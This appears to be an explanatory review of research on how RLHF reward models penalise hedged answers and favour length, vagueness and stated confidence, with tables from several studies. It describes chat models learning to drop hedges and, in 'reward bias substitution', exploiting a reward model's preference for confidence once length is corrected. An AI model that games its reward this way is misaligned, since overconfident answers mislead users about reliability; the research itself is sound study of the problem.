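A reward model is usually a language model whose last layer outputs a single number instead of predicting the next token. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, give the standard formula that links these scores to judgements about pairs of replies to the same prompt, known as the Bradley–Terry model. If reply A scores a and reply B scores b, then

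P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

If two replies have equal scores, each has a 50% probability of being preferred. A one-point gap gives the higher-scoring reply a probability of 73%, and a three-point gap gives it 95%. Training adjusts the scores so that the formula gives a high probability to the judgements people actually made. Only the gaps matter, because adding five points to the score of every reply to a prompt leaves the probabilities unchanged.

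The formula has no separate term for truth. If judges choose unhedged replies slightly more often, for whatever reason, the reward model can fit their choices better by scoring hedged replies lower.

### Hedging before and after preference training

The founding study of this problem, *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024), gave 284 multiple-choice questions to nine 2023 chat models from the GPT, Llama 2 and Claude families, using 49 different prompts. With the basic prompt, only 5% of answers contained a hedge or a strengthener. Prompts that asked the models to express their certainty raised this to 65%. Across all prompts except the basic one, 20% of answers contained strengtheners and 14% contained hedges. Answers with strengtheners were right 53% of the time and answers with hedges 32%, where guessing would give 25%. The wording was therefore some guide to whether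 an answer was right, but almost half of the answers with strengtheners were wrong.

In a comparison of three related OpenAI models, the preference for strengtheners appeared only after RLHF. The base model (davinci) and the SFT model (text-davinci-002) used more hedges than strengtheners, while the RLHF model (text-davinci-003) used more strengtheners than hedges. Llama 2 showed the same reversal between its base and chat versions. But the Llama chat models had gone through both SFT and RLHF, so the evidence that SFT alone did not cause the reversal comes from a single model, text-davinci-002.

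Zhou and colleagues then tested an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project, built on DeBERTa, a small language model. The prompts asked for the capital of a country, and the reward model scored only the opening of a reply, such as "I think it's", without the city. In a separate experiment, 25 people saw similar openings and chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up.

| Opening | Example | Average score | How often people relied on it |
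| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain | It's | 4.03 | 86% |
| Strengthened | I'm 100% certain it's | 0.82 | 89% |
| Hedged | I'm not sure, maybe it's | −1.86 | 10% |

The plain openings score 5.89 points higher on average than the hedged ones. For a single pair with that gap, the predicted probability that a judge prefers the plain opening is 1/(1 + exp(−5.89)), or 99.7%, so a judge would choose the hedged opening about once in 360 comparisons. The 2.68-point gap between strengthened and hedged openings implies a 94% preference for the strengthened one.

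These scores are consistent with how the chat models behaved. Plain statements score highest, so a model trained on such scores should normally use no marker of certainty or uncertainty. When a prompt requires one, a strengthener lowers the score less than a hedge does.

### What the annotators chose

The annotators' own preferences were much weaker. Zhou and colleagues found hedges in 5.02% of rejected texts and 4.47% of chosen ones in the four preference datasets used to train the reward model. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected texts (2.95% against 2.72%), so the annotators disliked hedges but did not favour emphasis. In direct comparisons, they chose hedged texts 9% less often than plain ones.

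A score gap of less than 0.2 would reproduce that 9%, whether it is a relative difference or a difference in percentage points. The reward model's gap was about 30 times as large. But the two figures are not fully comparable, because annotators judged complete texts, in which a hedge is one feature among many, while the reward model scored a few words that contained no answer, so its score could reflect little besides the wording.

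### What users do with a hedge

People in the reliance experiment treated plain statements almost exactly like strengthened ones. A reward model that trains a chat model to drop its hedges can therefore make users overconfident in its answers, even if the reward model doesn't favour words like "definitely".

Zhou and colleagues also tested how people respond over time. Three new groups of 25 played 50 rounds of a quiz with an AI agent named Marvin, and learned after each round whether they had chosen well. They earned a point for relying on a right answer, lost a point for relying on a wrong one, and earned nothing for looking the answer up.

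For the first group, Marvin always used strengtheners with right answers and hedges with wrong ones, and players made the right choice 97% of the time. For the second group, Marvin gave five wrong answers with strengtheners during the first 20 rounds and was calibrated afterwards. Those players were right 76% of the time in the early rounds and only 86% in the later ones. For the third group, Marvin hedged five right answers early on. Those players were right 66% of the time at first and 98% later.

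Overconfidence therefore did more lasting damage than underconfidence. It also affected how people read hedges. The second group relied on hedged answers 9% of the time, compared with 3% in the control setting, although every hedged answer they saw was wrong. The groups were small, and all the participants lived in the United States.

The effect of a hedge also depends on the language. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, found that GPT-4o hedged more in Japanese than in English when prompted to mark its certainty. But bilingual participants were also more likely to rely on a hedged answer when it was in Japanese.

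### The penalty in newer reward models

The DeBERTa reward model is old, and its successors are far more accurate. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) retested it alongside four newer models, including the top model on RewardBench 2, a standard reward-model benchmark. The test used complete answers this time, beginning with either "The answer is" or "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is".

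They argue that a good reward model should rank a plain right answer first, then a hedged right answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and a plain wrong answer last. They measured how often each model scored the right answer above a wrong one, first with both answers plain and then with only the right answer hedged. The table shows how much that rate fell, averaged over four sets of questions.

| Reward model | Accuracy lost when the right answer is hedged (points) | After correction (points) |
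| --- | --- | --- |
| DeBERTa | 9.4 | −3.6 |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 30.6 | −1.5 |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 23.1 | 1.8 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 22.6 | 0.5 |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 27.1 | 0.8 |

The average loss was 22.6 percentage points. On grade-school mathematics, Skywork Llama 8B scored a hedged correct answer above an unhedged wrong one only 26.5% of the time. A chat model trained on those scores would usually get a higher reward for the unhedged wrong answer.

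DeBERTa had the smallest penalty, partly because its accuracy was often close to chance, so it had little accuracy to lose. With complete answers, on questions it ranked correctly, it scored the plain version of the right answer above the hedged one 64% to 79% of the time, depending on the dataset. The newer models did so 85% to 100% of the time. The 99.7% calculated from the bare openings therefore overstates DeBERTa's bias on complete answers, but it is close to the rate for several newer models.

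Preferring the plain version is reasonable when the reward model ranks the answer correctly, but the newer models usually preferred it when they ranked the answer wrongly too. The one clear exception was AllenAI's model on a set of general-knowledge questions. It preferred the plain version 85% of the time when its ranking was right and 24% of the time when its ranking was wrong.

Fein and colleagues found that a simple correction revealed a similar pattern in the other models. They averaged a reward model's activations separately for hedged and plain answers, took the difference between the averages as the direction that represents hedging, and removed the component along that direction before the final score was computed. On MMLU, Skywork Llama 8B had favored the plain version more than 98% of the time, whether its ranking was right or wrong. After the correction, it favored the plain version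 65% of the time when its ranking was right and 34% when it was wrong. The model's activations therefore contained usable information about its uncertainty, which the penalty on hedging had masked. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%. They did not train a chat model with the corrected scores, so the effect on a chat model's hedging is unknown.

Reward models can also favour stated confidence. When Leng and colleagues (2025) added confidence ratings to otherwise identical replies, reward models gave higher scores to the replies with higher ratings. Fein and colleagues adapted the test by adding "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to right answers. Ideally, a reward model would favour "high" on questions it ranks correctly and "low" on the others. The rank correlation between the favoured level and a correct ranking ranged from 0.00 to 0.35 across the five models. Removing the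 directions associated with the three levels raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in Skywork Qwen 8B. The same correction at full strength lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork Llama 8B, whose preference for confidence had partly reflected whether it ranked the question correctly.

### Longer answers and vaguer ones

Singhal and colleagues (2024) found that the chosen replies in preference data tended to be longer, and that chat models trained with RLHF learned to write longer replies. A reward model can learn to treat length as a sign of thoroughness, even when the extra words add nothing.

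Bharadwaj and colleagues tested reward models on pairs of replies that differed mainly in one feature. GPT-4o rewrote each reply to exaggerate the feature, then rewrote the result to undo the change, so that both versions had been through a rewrite. People also judged 100 pairs for each feature. The reward models preferred the longer version in 60% of pairs and the version formatted as a list in 90%. Across the five features tested, the average correlation between a feature and the preferred reply was +0.36 for a reward model's choices and −0.12 for people's.

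Not all newer reward models favour length, however. Fein and colleagues tested reward models on correct solutions to mathematics problems, each in a concise version of about 170 words and a padded version of about 480. DeBERTa scored the concise version above a wrong solution 50% of the time and the padded version 84% of the time. For AllenAI's model, the figures were 81% for the concise version and 56% for the padded one, and the three Skywork models also did worse with padded solutions. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected, at least for mathematics.

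Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested vagueness, which they define as making many unspecific claims instead of a few specific ones. For example, a vague reply says that exercise "supports health, and enhances well-being", while a specific one says that it reduces visceral fat and so lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. On questions about language-processing research, the reward models disagreed with most human judges on more than half of such pairs, usually because the models scored the vague reply higher.

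A reward model can prefer vague answers and also penalise hedging, because vagueness is different from stated doubt. For example, "The first Tour took place early in the twentieth century" is vague but expresses no doubt. A model that gives 1903 a probability of 40% could write this, or it could write the more specific "I think the first Tour took place in 1903". Only the second sentence gives the reader the model's best guess and a warning that it may be wrong. A reward model with both biases favours vague answers that sound confident. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague claims escape criticism because they are harder to prove false.

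A vague answer can be honest. In the Tour de France example, the model gives 1901, 1903 and 1904 a combined probability of 85%, so "between 1901 and 1904" is better supported than any single year. In the reinforcement learning experiment of Kang and colleagues, replies about obscure subjects became vaguer, which may have been an improvement for the same reason. But a reward model that generally scores vague replies higher also does so when the chat model could have given the exact year, so a reader can't take a vague reply as a sign of doubt.

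### What happens when developers correct only length

Caveats make an answer longer, so a reward model's preference for length can encourage them while its penalty on hedging discourages them. If developers remove the reward for length, the penalty may have more effect than before.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, analyse a simple case in which the features of replies follow a normal distribution and the reward is their sum. Suppose the features are length, confidence and quality. Training then shifts average confidence by

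[variance of confidence + covariance with length + covariance with quality] / β

where β controls how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. Let β and the variance be 1, and let confidence be unrelated to quality. If the model's longer replies tend to contain more hedges, the covariance with length is negative, say −0.5. Training then raises confidence by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. Without the reward for length, the middle term disappears and confidence rises by 1, twice as much.

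If a model's longer replies are instead full of confident detail, the covariance between length and confidence is positive, and removing the reward for length makes the model less confident. The same correction to the same reward model can therefore have opposite effects on the confidence of two chat models. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of replies can distinguish a successful correction from one that shifts the problem to another feature. To tell these apart, developers have to train a model, or at least select among its replies, and then measure the other features.

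They ran such a test on Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, using GRPO with scores from Skywork Llama 8B. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from each score for every 100 tokens. At the highest setting, a nine-token hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" would lower the score by 0.72 points, on top of whatever the reward model deducts for doubt. The table shows averages over four training runs per setting.

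| | Original | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reply length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Stated confidence on TriviaQA | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| ECE | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| AUROC | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The highest length penalty shortened replies as intended and left multiple-choice accuracy unchanged, but calibration became much worse on trivia questions. Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, because training shifted from exploiting the reward model's preference for length to exploiting its preference for confidence.

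The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points with no penalty to 43 with the highest, but 15 of the additional 19 points came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. The model's failure to become less confident as its accuracy fell is a serious fault, but it is weaker evidence that training favored confidence as a substitute for length than a large rise in confidence would have been. Lamparth and colleagues did not count hedges or abstentions, and the four runs at the highest setting varied widely.

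Such side effects are easy to miss. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting reward or preference biases, and none reported enough to rule out substitution. They also retested a correction that subtracts the typical score for a reply's length. Over a whole set of everyday requests, it reduced the average correlation between score and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But among replies to the same request, which compete with each other during training, the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12.

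Correcting several biases together may work better than correcting just one. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) learns a separate adjustment to a reward model's final layer for each of several features, including length and confidence, then applies those that most affect the scores on a new dataset. Across five reward models, combining adjustments raised average accuracy on three bias tests by 7 to 18 points, more than the best single adjustment did. Chat models trained on the adjusted scores were less wordy and flattered users less, but these two results don't show whether the models also hedged more appropriately.

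### Fine-tuning data or preference training

The effect of a reward model on hedging depends on what supervised fine-tuning has left. In the idealised form of RLHF that Lamparth and colleagues use, training multiplies the probability of each reply by exp(score/β) and rescales. Suppose a model hedges in 30% of its replies after SFT, the hedged replies score one point lower than the rest, and β is 1. After preference training, the share of hedged replies is

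0.30 × exp(−1) / (0.30 × exp(−1) + 0.70) = 0.14

With a gap of three points, it falls to 2%. A model that never hedged after SFT would still never hedge. Someone who tests only the released chat model and finds no hedges cannot tell whether terse training answers or a reward model removed them.

Part of the overconfidence that people attribute to terse SFT data may therefore arise at this later stage. Zhou and colleagues' comparison of OpenAI models supports this, as does the evidence that calibration error was lower after SFT than after DPO. Reward models may also affect the SFT data. When developers fine-tune on an existing chat model's replies, those replies may lack hedges because of that model's own preference training.

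Preference training does not always make a model less willing to express doubt. In Tülu 3, abstention generally improved during both SFT and DPO. In the experiment by Lamparth and colleagues, 600 steps of training without a length penalty left stated confidence and its calibration almost unchanged, even though the reward model penalises hedges heavily. But the starting model had already been through its developer's post-training and stated 81% confidence while being right 56% of the time, so much of the overconfidence may have arisen earlier.

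When Hu et al. and Shen et al. fine-tuned chat models on definite answers, the models almost entirely stopped abstaining. A reward model can't explain this either, because it happened during SFT alone.
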